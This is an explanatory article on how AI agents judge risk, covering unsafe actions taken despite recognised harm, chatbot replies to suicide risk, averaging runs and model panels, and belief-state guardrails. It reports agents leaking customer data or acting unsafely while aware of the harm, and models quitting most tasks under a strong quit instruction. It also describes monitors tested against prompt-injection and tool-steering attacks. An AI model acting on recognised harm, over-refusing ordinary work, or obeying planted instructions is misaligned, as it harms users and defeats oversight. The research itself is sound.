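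When models read a summary of a situation and were asked whether the action was risky, they said yes more than 98% of the time. When they read the full record of the agent's work, they noticed the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When they had to choose the next action themselves, they acted completely safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

Random decoding explains little of this gap, since the researchers set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed. But the test probably exaggerates the gap. Every situation was risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly on the first two versions. The researchers also selected situations in which agents had already acted dangerously, which makes safe actions look rarer than they are in ordinary use.

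When a second copy of GPT-4o checked each proposed action, using a summary of the situation in general terms, the rate of safe actions rose from 9% to 72%, compared with 54% when the prompt included a safety reminder.

Newer models still have this problem. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off records of agents' work just before a risky decision and had 20 models choose the next step. The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where they could do the task safely, and in 27% to 40% of cases where they could not.

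Models generally acted more safely when their reasoning identified the risk, but Llama 3.1 8B still acted unsafely about half the time even after spelling out the harmful consequences. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) classifies such behaviour as "aware but still executes".

Small changes in the situation also reversed safe decisions. When Shang and colleagues removed a chance for someone to review the action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe decisions became unsafe. In one scenario, models at first held back customers' personal data, then sent it outside the company once the user had approved the transfer in advance and gone offline. The panel of LLM judges agreed with people about an action's safety only 79% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

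Explicitly telling an agent when to quit is sometimes enough to change its behaviour. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models that they must quit a task if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

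Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the stronger instruction, and its safety score more than doubled. The benchmark's tasks have missing or ambiguous instructions, so stopping is often sensible, but an agent that quit ordinary tasks at that rate would be of little use.

### When signs of suicide risk accumulate

In a conversation about suicide, becoming more cautious can mean talking about the danger more openly or withdrawing from the user. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, did both. They had 43 mental-health professionals and trainees play fictional clients who each revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt, one per message. The participants then marked whether each of the model's 829 replies acknowledged the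 risk, showed concern, suggested help and invited the client to keep talking.

As the risk factors accumulated, the odds that the model would acknowledge the danger rose by 62% roughly every two turns. But the model also became less likely to invite the client to continue. When a client mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from 5% in the first turn to 0.8% in the seventh. The researchers consider this contrary to good clinical practice because a person in distress may experience it as rejection.

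The model's response also depended on the type of risk factor. In the first turn, it acknowledged the risk 85% of the time when the client mentioned past self-injury, but only 27% of the time when the client mentioned past suicidal thoughts. A single threshold on a risk score could not describe this behaviour, because the model grew more responsive in one way and less responsive in another.

The study doesn't show whether the growing risk caused the withdrawal. Each message added one risk factor, so the model might have issued fewer invitations because the conversation was getting longer. A comparison with equally long conversations that contained no new signs of risk would separate the two explanations. The researchers also tested only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, so the results may differ for other chatbots or other orders.

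## Does averaging several runs or several models help?

Averaging repeated runs of one model makes its risk score steadier, but it doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently. Adding other models can correct some of those errors, though the gain is usually small because different models tend to be wrong about the same cases.

### Ways to combine scores

The simplest method is to run the model several times on the same input and take the mean. Suppose five runs on the folder request give 0.52, 0.55, 0.57, 0.58 and 0.95. The mean is 0.63, so the cloud agent asks for confirmation, even though four of the five scores are below its threshold of 0.60. The median (the middle score) is 0.57, which would let the agent proceed. A majority vote turns each score into "proceed" or "ask" and takes the more common outcome. With an odd number of runs, this gives the same decision as comparing the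 median with the threshold.

Ignoring the 0.95 is sensible if that run misread the request, but not if it was the only one that noticed the nightly job. The median is also a little noisier than the mean when the noise is normally distributed. For a request that averages 0.55, the mean of five runs reaches 0.60 on 13% of checks, and the median does on 17%. More elaborate formulas may not be worth using. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system that predicts world events, found that minor variations on the simple mean brought no meaningful improvement.

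A panel uses different models instead of repeated runs and combines their scores in the same ways. The Delphi method, which RAND developed for human experts in the 1950s, adds rounds of revision. The experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and estimate again.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose the true probability of loss is *p*, the model's scores are too high or too low by *b* on average, and each run adds independent noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of the mean of *n* runs is

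E[(mean score − *p*)²] = *b*² + σ²/*n*

If the true chance of loss from deleting the folder is 0.80 and the scores average 0.55, *b*² is 0.0625. The expected squared error is 0.0725 with one run and 0.0645 with five, and averaging more runs cannot bring it below 0.0625.

Averaging helps stability much more. Five runs cut the standard deviation of the cloud agent's score from 0.10 to 0.045, and the chance of crossing the threshold from 31% to 13% per check. Over ten checks, though, the chance of at least one crossing is still about 76%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 27 runs at every turn. Carrying information over from earlier turns could take less computation.

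A steadier score can also make a bad decision more consistent. If the true chance of loss is 0.80, the agent should ask for confirmation, but averaging five runs lowers the chance that it asks from 31% to 13%.

These figures assume that the noise in each run is independent. If half of the variance comes from something all five runs share, such as a misleading earlier reply, the agent still crosses the threshold on 26% of checks. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that errors at different steps of an agent's work tend to be related.

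In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 on forecasting questions improved its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the noise was independent, this improvement implies a standard deviation of about 0.105 between runs, close to the 0.10 in the running example. Unlimited runs would then only bring the score down to about 0.141. Averaging improved consistency much more. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, and the squared error in that sum fell by 76%.

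### How many runs are enough?

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how quickly safety scores settle as more runs are averaged. Their tool works much like Anthropic's Petri. Its judge grades each conversation on a five-level severity scale, and the tool converts the grade to a score from 0 to 100. The researchers ran each scenario ten times and compared averages over fewer runs with the ten-run average.

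For models with ordinary safety training, the typical difference fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and it fell fastest between one and five runs. Models whose tendency to refuse had been removed settled sooner, and their difference was below 2 points from three runs onwards. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs make a scenario's score stable to within about one point.

That is too optimistic if the aim is to find the model's long-run average. Any nine of the ten runs must have nearly the same average as all ten, because they are mostly the same runs. If the noise is independent, the difference between the average of *k* runs and the ten-run average should be proportional to √(1/*k* − 1/10). It should therefore fall ninefold between one run and nine, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Their results imply that a single run has a standard deviation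 of about 11 points, so a ten-run average would typically be about 3 points from the average of very many runs. That may still be precise enough for their purpose, since they compare models that differ by 5 to 20 points and average over many scenarios.

Verdicts on which of two answers is better show a similar pattern. In Yagubyan's tests of two older OpenAI judges on 29 tasks, a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took about three runs to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. One run was enough to reach 90% on clear cases, but unclear cases needed 15. A fixed number of repeats therefore wastes runs on most cases and is too small for the unclear ones, which matter most.

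### Panels of different models

Unlike repeated runs, a panel can average out one model's bias, such as a judge that grades more strictly than the others. How well this works depends on whether the models make different errors. Here a model's error is the distance between its score and the truth, including both bias and noise. If *k* models have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of models has errors that correlate at ρ across scenarios, the variance of the panel's mean error is

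σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k* = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*k*

The formula comes from adding *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by *k*². Adding models shrinks only the part that is divided by *k*, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The table shows the standard deviation of the panel's error when each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Models | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
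|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| 9 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.091 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.071 | 0.089 |

At a correlation of 0.5, three models remove most of what any panel could remove, and the next six add very little.

#### How correlated are the errors?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. Dividing nine by 1 + 8 × 0.39 gives 2.2, so the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Five judges provided 90% of that.

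The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other data sets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe. Asking the models to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46.

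In tests on other tasks, combining models mostly failed to beat the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the correct answer. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean and median of four models' forecasts only matched the best single model.

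*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This figure overstates how much the models share mistakes, because it compares each probability with an outcome of 0 or 1. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have identical errors on every toss. Kohli's 0.39 doesn't have this problem, but it comes from judging sentences. None of these studies measured the correlation for risk scores of agents' actions, which an operator would need.

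#### Choosing the members

A panel's mean can't have a larger squared error than its members have on average. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the exact relation, which holds for any single case:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean

Suppose three models score the folder request 0.40, 0.50 and 0.90, and the deletion does cause serious loss. Their squared errors average 0.207, and their squared distances from the mean score of 0.60 average 0.047. The squared error of the mean score is the difference, 0.160. This is lower than the models' average error but much higher than the 0.010 for the model that gave 0.90. An operator with enough labelled cases to identify the best model may do better with that model alone. Without such cases, averaging at least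 protects against picking a bad one.

The relation also explains why averaging similar models helps so little. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models forecast 104 football matches, and averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model. The models' probabilities for a win, draw or loss were therefore typically about 4 percentage points from the group's average.

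Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The best mix used two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed more from the others, and leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. The researchers chose the best of 101 mixes on the same 113 questions they used to score them, so some of the winning mix's advantage is probably luck.

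Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but in Kohli's panel the difference was small, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Accurate models also tend to share more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models respond to open-ended prompts. Panels they chose by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other panels of equally capable models.

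More sophisticated ways of combining the scores have had mixed results. Weighting judges by their accuracy barely helped Kohli's panel. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) had more success by keeping each judge's whole distribution of scores and learning which judges to trust on each example. It beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 tests, but it needs labelled examples, and the best method depended on the task and the judges.

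### Simulated experts who revise

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) runs the Delphi method with language models in place of human experts. For each quantity, five copies of a model receive the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each writes an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another model call, acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and arguments without attribution. The simulated experts then revise their estimates, and the final answer is usually the mean or median.

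The estimates were fairly accurate where the researchers could check them. In one test, panels predicted how often an AI agent would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. But these panels gave only one round of estimates, and the researchers compared them with simple averages of the other agents' results rather than with a single run, so the test doesn't show that averaging or revision helped.

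The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Discussion made agreement within one model a worse guide to agreement between models. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a human study of ransomware risk with language-model personas, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after reading the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after. An operator who looked only at the final round of one panel would see near-perfect agreement, even though switching models would change the estimate by almost nine times as much as switching personas.

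On one question in that study, revision removed a correct answer. The expert personas had to estimate the average ransom among victims who pay, starting from a figure of $550,000. The evidence also mentioned that only 30% of victims pay. Four of the five Opus personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth read the question correctly and estimated $575,000, but lowered its answer to $275,000 after learning that its estimate was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its correct answer. Averaging could not have corrected the misreading, because most of the Opus personas shared it. When the researchers reworded the question, every persona started from about the right figure.

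Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between different models. For the cloud agent, that means saving the separate scores before any model sees another's.

### Using the spread instead of averaging it away

Suppose ten runs on one request all score 0.55, while ten runs on another score 0.15 five times and 0.95 five times. Both average 0.55, but the split in the second set suggests two incompatible readings of the request. Asking the user might show which reading is right, so a question is more useful here than the average alone would indicate.

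*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea, called Belief-Augmented Generation. The model answers a question ten times. It then receives the question again with its ten answers and instructions to answer directly if the answers agree, ask for clarification if they reflect different readings of the question, and decline to answer if they contradict each other on facts. If the user clarifies, the model can repeat the process before giving a final answer.

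The test covered six models and 1,832 real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Without the method, the models asked for clarification or declined only about 3% of the time. With it, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 40.1% to between 58.8% and 63.8%, depending on the prompt. Offering the same three options without showing the ten answers raised it to only 42.8%. The ten answers helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much less. Its accuracy rose from 59.1% to 67.4% with the options alone, and to at most 69.8% with the answers as well.

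The models were good at recognising questions they could answer. Qwen3-14B would have been right on 68.5% of the questions it chose to answer directly, but on only 12.2% of those it declined. The models were poor at judging when to ask for clarification. Depending on the model, 55% to 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 58.5% of all the questions. Sometimes a model treated its own factual errors, such as film adaptations that don't exist, as ambiguity in the question. An agent that did this would ask users unnecessary questions.

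A small spread also doesn't guarantee safety, because several runs can agree on a wrong answer. They can also agree that the risk is high. Ten identical scores of 0.55 have no spread, even though a score of 0.55 means loss is about as likely as not. A large spread is best treated as an extra reason to ask or investigate, and a high score should be taken seriously however small the spread is.

Asking the agent how confident it is may not be an adequate substitute for running it ten times, although it would take less compute. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

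### Repeating only near the threshold

Five runs cost roughly five times as much as one. A server can process them in parallel, so they needn't take five times as long, but the agent has to wait for the slowest. Belief-Augmented Generation adds another step after the ten parallel runs. A two-round Delphi panel needs at least three steps and 11 calls: five estimates, one summary and five revisions. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's experiments, GPT-5.1 produced five estimates this way in five minutes for $1.69. That is quick for a written risk assessment, since a human Delphi study takes months, but a minute's delay at every turn would make the cloud agent tedious to use.

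Most requests don't need repeated runs. The agent could score each request once and run the model four more times only if the score is within 0.15 of the threshold (here, between 0.45 and 0.75). A request whose scores average 0.25 would need 1.1 runs on average, and one whose scores average 0.55 would need 4.3. For the folder request, the agent would ask for confirmation on 14% of checks, almost as few as the 13% it would with five runs every time. If one request in 20 were as borderline as the folder request and the rest averaged 0.25, the agent would need about 1.25 runs per request.

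Evaluations already adjust the number of runs for each item. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute describes a system that stops testing an item once its result is precise enough. In nine tests, the system removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more runs to the items whose scores vary most. For an agent, the score's distance from the threshold also matters, because noise is harmless if it never changes the action. The same principle can be used to choose which models to call. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) considers sending only risky cases to a specialist safety judge.

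The main danger of this approach is that one misleading score can end the process. If a model scores a request 0.15 on half its runs and 0.95 on the other half, a first score of 0.15 lets the deletion go ahead without a second check. Two-peaked scores were also a problem in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), where a statistical method that assumed a single peak produced uncertainty intervals that contained the right result only 13% to 23% of the time. Where missing a danger would be very harmful, the agent should repeat the check over a much wider range of low scores, or before every irreversible action regardless of the score.

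The number of repeats also needs a limit. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation methods, notes that near-ties can use up almost the whole budget. If the cloud agent's score averaged 0.59, it would take about 270 runs to put the mean on the correct side of 0.60 with 95% probability, and asking the user would be quicker.

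## Does keeping the belief state outside the model help?

Averaging several runs steadies the cloud agent's score at one turn but does not connect it to earlier scores. Another remedy is to have ordinary software keep a belief state, a record of how probable each possible hidden situation is, from turn to turn. The model reads each new message and outputs what the message suggests. Separate code combines that output with the stored probabilities, and a fixed rule picks the action.

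Keeping the belief state outside the model should make judgements steadier, because code does the same arithmetic every time and can limit how far one odd reading moves the result. Several experiments suggest that remembering earlier turns helps a system detect danger, but there is much less evidence that it makes judgements more repeatable.

### Where the idea comes from

Older dialogue systems, such as those that booked restaurants, kept a separate record of what the user wanted, including the area and price range. A component called a dialogue-state tracker updated this record before each reply, and the system used it to search its database. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) contrasts these systems with language models, which act directly on the text of the conversation and keep no separate record.

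*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses the mathematics of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that has to act without seeing the true state of the world. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the chance of moving from one to another, the chance of each observation in each state, and the value of each action. The paper relies on the classical result that the belief state contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action, so an agent with correct probabilities doesn't need to keep the conversation.

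Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, trace this method's use in conversation to Williams and Young (2007). The systems in that earlier work understood users only through narrow, error-prone components and replied mostly from templates. Language models are much better at understanding and replying, so the old design may work better with a model interpreting what users say.

Two findings also support doing the updating outside the model. In repeated games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs about its opponent changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. In BayesBench, larger models were better at recognising the type of user but often worse at using that to make a prediction.

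Vatsa and Eiers had a model estimate probabilities in a simulated coding task where they knew the true values, and had a standard algorithm choose actions from the estimates. The algorithm's decisions were as good as those based on the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it chose the actions itself. The model apparently had the information it needed but didn't use it well.

### Dixon's filter, step by step

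Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, developed a method for judging the state of financial markets that works for any fixed list of hidden situations. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence in each situation, and nobody knows that for an email or a chat message. Dixon uses the model's own reading instead, which gives a probability for each situation *s*:

new belief(*s*) ∝ predicted belief(*s*) × reading(*s*)^η

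The symbol ∝ means that the code rescales the results so that they sum to one. The exponent η (eta) sets how much the model's reading counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (full strength). Dixon recommends a value below 1 because models can be overconfident.

For the cloud agent, suppose the hidden situation is whether the folder is in use, and deletion causes serious loss only if it is in use. The agent starts with a belief of 0.20 that the folder is in use. The folder's status has a 0.95 chance of staying the same from one turn to the next, and η is 0.5.

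1. The code predicts the current status before looking at the new message. The chance that the folder is in use is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.23.
2. The model reads the message and returns 0.7 for "in use" and 0.3 for "not in use".
3. The code raises both numbers to the power of 0.5, which gives 0.84 and 0.55.
4. It multiplies them by the predicted beliefs of 0.23 and 0.77, which gives 0.19 and 0.42.
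5. It divides 0.19 by the sum of the two, and the new belief is 0.31.

If the model had returned 0.4 on another run, the new belief would have been 0.20. A gap of 0.30 between the readings therefore shrinks to 0.12 between the beliefs.

Dixon proves that this update is a compromise between the prediction and the reading. If *b̃* is the predicted belief and *q* the reading, the new belief is the one distribution *b* that minimises

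D(*b* ‖ *b̃*) − η Σₛ *b*(*s*) log *q*(*s*)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *b* is from the prediction. The second term favours values of *b* that put probability where the reading does.

#### The cost is delay

A filter that limits the effect of a single wrong reading does the same to a correct one. The table shows what happens when the model returns 0.7 at every turn.

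| Readings of 0.7 in a row | Belief with η = 0.5 | Belief with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

With η at 0.5, the agent needs four such readings to pass its threshold of 0.60, whereas an agent that used the raw reading would ask for confirmation immediately. If the user requests the deletion in the first message, the filtered agent will go ahead before its belief reaches the threshold. An operator could let one very high reading stop an irreversible action regardless of the stored belief, but that would bring back some of the noise.

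The prediction step can also introduce errors. If every reading is an uninformative 0.5, the belief still climbs from 0.20 to 0.40 over ten turns, because the code assumes that the folder's status may have changed. This rise is correct if people start and stop using folders at the assumed rate. Otherwise, it is drift introduced by the code. Omitting the step is a mistake when the status can change, and Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm omitted it. In the example, omitting it would give 0.28 instead of 0.31 on every run.

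### Steadier between turns, but not always between runs

The fall from 0.30 to 0.12 is for one update from the same starting belief. Over a longer conversation, the code also stores the errors from earlier readings.

Suppose the readings average 0.50 with independent noise of standard deviation 0.10, and the belief starts at 0.50. After one turn, the belief's standard deviation across runs is about 0.05, half that of the readings. After ten turns, it is roughly 0.10, so the belief is no more repeatable than a single reading.

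The filter makes each conversation smoother, reducing the standard deviation of the change between turns from 0.14 for the raw readings to about 0.05. In effect, it turns independent noise into persistent noise, so the agent switches less often between proceeding and asking, but chance differences between users last longer.

A lower η reduces the variation between runs but adds delay. Averaging several readings before each update also reduces the variation, without that delay, but each extra reading takes more compute.

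### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula assumes that each reading covers only new evidence. Many systems show the model the whole conversation at every turn, so one early message can influence every later reading.

Suppose the user mentions the nightly job once and then makes small talk for nine turns. The model rereads everything each turn and returns 0.7 every time, which may be a good judgement of the whole conversation. The filter counts the ten outputs as separate pieces of evidence, so the belief rises from 0.20 to 0.89, although the user has said only one relevant thing. An η below 1 slows this but doesn't prevent it.

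Showing the model only the latest message would avoid the problem, but a message such as "yes, that one" is unclear without the earlier ones. A compromise is to show the earlier messages as background and ask only how much more likely the latest one is if the folder is in use than if it isn't. This is the ratio used in Bayes' rule, although models may struggle to leave out evidence from the earlier messages that has already been counted.

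Base rates can cause a similar error. If only a fifth of old folders are in use, a model given that base rate may reasonably return 0.20 after an empty message such as "thanks". The filter treats that 0.20 as evidence against the folder being in use and lowers the belief from 0.20 to 0.13. Asking for the ratio would fix this too, because the right ratio for "thanks" is about 1.

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine is stricter. Code updates the belief once per observation, and the model that chooses the action receives only the resulting probabilities. Two conversations that justify the same belief therefore give the model the same input, even if their wording differs. Chattopadhayay and Halder report better results, better calibration and more consistent decisions than with six alternatives, including a model that tracked its beliefs in its own words.

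However, they gave the code the exact probabilities that govern both test tasks, a standard puzzle about finding a tiger behind one of two doors and a simulated network-security task. The cloud agent's operator has no such probabilities for what users might say. The experiment supports exact updating when the probabilities are known, but it did not test what happens when a model has to supply them.

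### The designs that exist

Other systems divide the work differently, and some let a language model update the belief state. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (Singh, Pahuja and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust agent, built at Fujitsu, that protects an assistant with access to documents and tools. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* presents a framework that scores "conversational risk accumulation", in which harmless-looking messages add up to something harmful. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast screen for agents' actions.

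*BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for games and negotiations in which a player has to work out what the other player knows. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes uncertainty from one step of an agent's work to the next. Dokme and Heck's State–Action Controller corrects database queries in booking conversations. OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation into another.

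| Design | What it stores | What updates it | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu trust agent | A written summary of suspicions and past decisions | GPT-4o rewrites it at each checkpoint | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Conversational risk accumulation | Distance from the opening topic, disclosed facts, and the trend in refusals | Fixed code, with a small trained network in the stronger version | Separation of harmful from harmless conversations |
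| DreamGuard | A fixed-size set of numbers and running averages of risk scores | A small recurrent network and fixed formulas | Detection, false alarms, and how early it intervenes |
| BEDA | Probabilities that listed facts are true and that the other player knows them | Two small trained text encoders | Success in dialogue games |
| LProp | Candidate answers, each with a weight and numerical notes | A small trained network | Accuracy and detection of errors |
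| State–Action Controller | No predicted state between turns | Code edits each query, guided by the model's internal activity | Correct queries and completed bookings |
| OpenAI's safety summaries | Short factual notes, kept for a limited time | A model trained for safety reasoning | Safe replies in test conversations |

LProp's risk estimate is the method closest to Dixon's filter. It also makes a prediction and then combines it with the new observation, but a network learns the transition probabilities and the weight of each observation from examples, so they don't have to be set by hand. LProp and the State–Action Controller both need access to the model's internal activity, so neither works with most closed models.

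### Does remembering earlier turns catch more danger?

The Fujitsu trust agent checks the user's request, the assistant's planned action, retrieved documents, tool outputs and the final reply. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o reads the previous summary and the new item, updates the summary, and approves, cleans up or blocks the item. The belief state is therefore kept outside the main assistant, but a single language model still reads the evidence, updates the belief and applies the policy.

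Singh and colleagues tested this approach on 43,774 attacks. In an experiment with instructions planted in documents, attacks succeeded 76.5% of the time with no protection, 56.7% with checkpoints but no summary, and 30.3% with both. The agent blocked 42 times with the summary and 45 times without it, so more frequent blocking doesn't explain the summary's benefit.

The exact size of the benefit is less certain. In the paper's main results, the full system let through only 15.7% of attacks of the same type, so the experiment on removing the summary probably used different cases or settings. The trust agent was much weaker against attacks that steer the assistant towards the wrong tool, reducing their success rate only from 82.1% to 63.5%. Singh and colleagues think such attacks can look the same as legitimate requests, so no amount of memory will separate them. The checks raised the average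 response time from 2.6 to 8.6 seconds.

OpenAI tested its safety summaries with GPT-5.5 Instant on situations in which the danger becomes clear only across several conversations. Safe replies increased by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 52% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%. It also trained the model to use this kind of context, so the summaries may not account for all of the gains. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

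DreamGuard uses a recurrent network to keep a record of what the agent has already done. Without that network, it caught every dangerous run, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 73.7%. Removing the running averages had a smaller effect, lowering the share of dangerous runs caught from 77.2% to 70.1% and leaving false alarms about the same.

These comparisons mostly show that memory is better than no memory. The Fujitsu and DreamGuard experiments did not compare the stored state with having the same model reread the whole conversation at every turn, which is also a form of memory. Singh and colleagues chose a summary over the full record mainly to save computation. Rereading everything so far at every checkpoint makes the total text processed grow with the square of the number of checkpoints.

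#### Stored state against rereading

*Stateful Guardrails* does include the comparison. Its simple version, which adds three signals with fixed weights, scored about 0.60 on the first version of the benchmark and 0.52 on a later one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless conversations. A search for better weights raised the later score to 0.78, but put 95% of the weight on the trend in refusals.

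The version with a small trained network did much better. It scored 0.919 on 972 conversations with real people's messages, after training only on artificial ones. On the same conversations, two safety models that read the whole transcript scored 0.997 (Qwen3Guard, a small model) and 0.695 (Llama Guard 3). The choice of model evidently mattered more than whether the state was stored outside it. The stored version also has the advantage that it gives a score at every turn without reprocessing the whole conversation.

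### Rewriting the state or editing it

A language model that rewrites the whole state at every turn can damage entries that were already right. Dokme and Heck measured this in simulated bookings with five open models and 1,000 goals per model. In one method, the model listed everything the user currently wanted, and code built a database query from the list. When the model's own query had been correct, this method left it correct only 50.3% of the time. Giving the model examples raised that to just over 52%.

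The State–Action Controller starts from the model's own query and changes only the parts that look wrong. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity to estimate which requirements are active, such as a price range or a number of guests. Code adds a missing requirement if its probability is above 0.70 and removes an existing one if its probability is below 0.50, unless the user's words still support it. The requirements' values come from the user's latest explicit statement. This left 96.5% of correct queries correct and raised the share of exactly right queries from 31.8% to 62.1%.

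Completed bookings rose less, from 27.2% to 37.1%. Even with queries built from the true state, the models completed only 42.3% of bookings, so most of the remaining failures came from something other than the query. Similarly, a perfect belief that the folder is in use won't protect it if the agent acts badly on that belief. Dokme and Heck say the controller isn't a safety mechanism for high-stakes use.

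They also found that when a user changed their mind, both the old and new values continued to influence the query. Blocking access to the original mention repaired 17 of the 28 errors in which one model had used an outdated value, and 47 of 121 such errors for another model. If the cloud agent's code stores "not in use" while the model that picks the action can still read an earlier "in use", the earlier statement may still affect its choice. This is an argument for hiding the raw conversation from that model, as the Belief-State Engine does.

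BEDA tests whether the content of the stored beliefs matters. In one of its games, a player tries to mislead an opponent about where something is hidden. GPT-4.1-nano succeeded 52.7% of the time without stored beliefs, 73.3% with them, and 59.3% when they were replaced with random beliefs. About a third of the gain may therefore come from having a structured list in the prompt, whether or not the list is accurate. Tests of a risk-scoring agent could include the same control.

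### Who measured repeatability?

None of the seven designs in the table has a reported test of how much a judgement changes when the same conversation is run again. The reported results measure attacks stopped, harmful conversations found, or games won.

The Fujitsu evaluation ran at temperature 0 and reports only the share of attacks that succeed. BEDA ran each version of the game above three times but published only the averages, so readers can't see the spread. LProp's tests average over several training seeds, which shows how much results depend on training rather than how much one trained system varies. Dixon's market study doesn't compare the filtered beliefs with repeated raw readings. Its list of settings also leaves out η and the transition probabilities, which readers would need to reproduce the smoothing.

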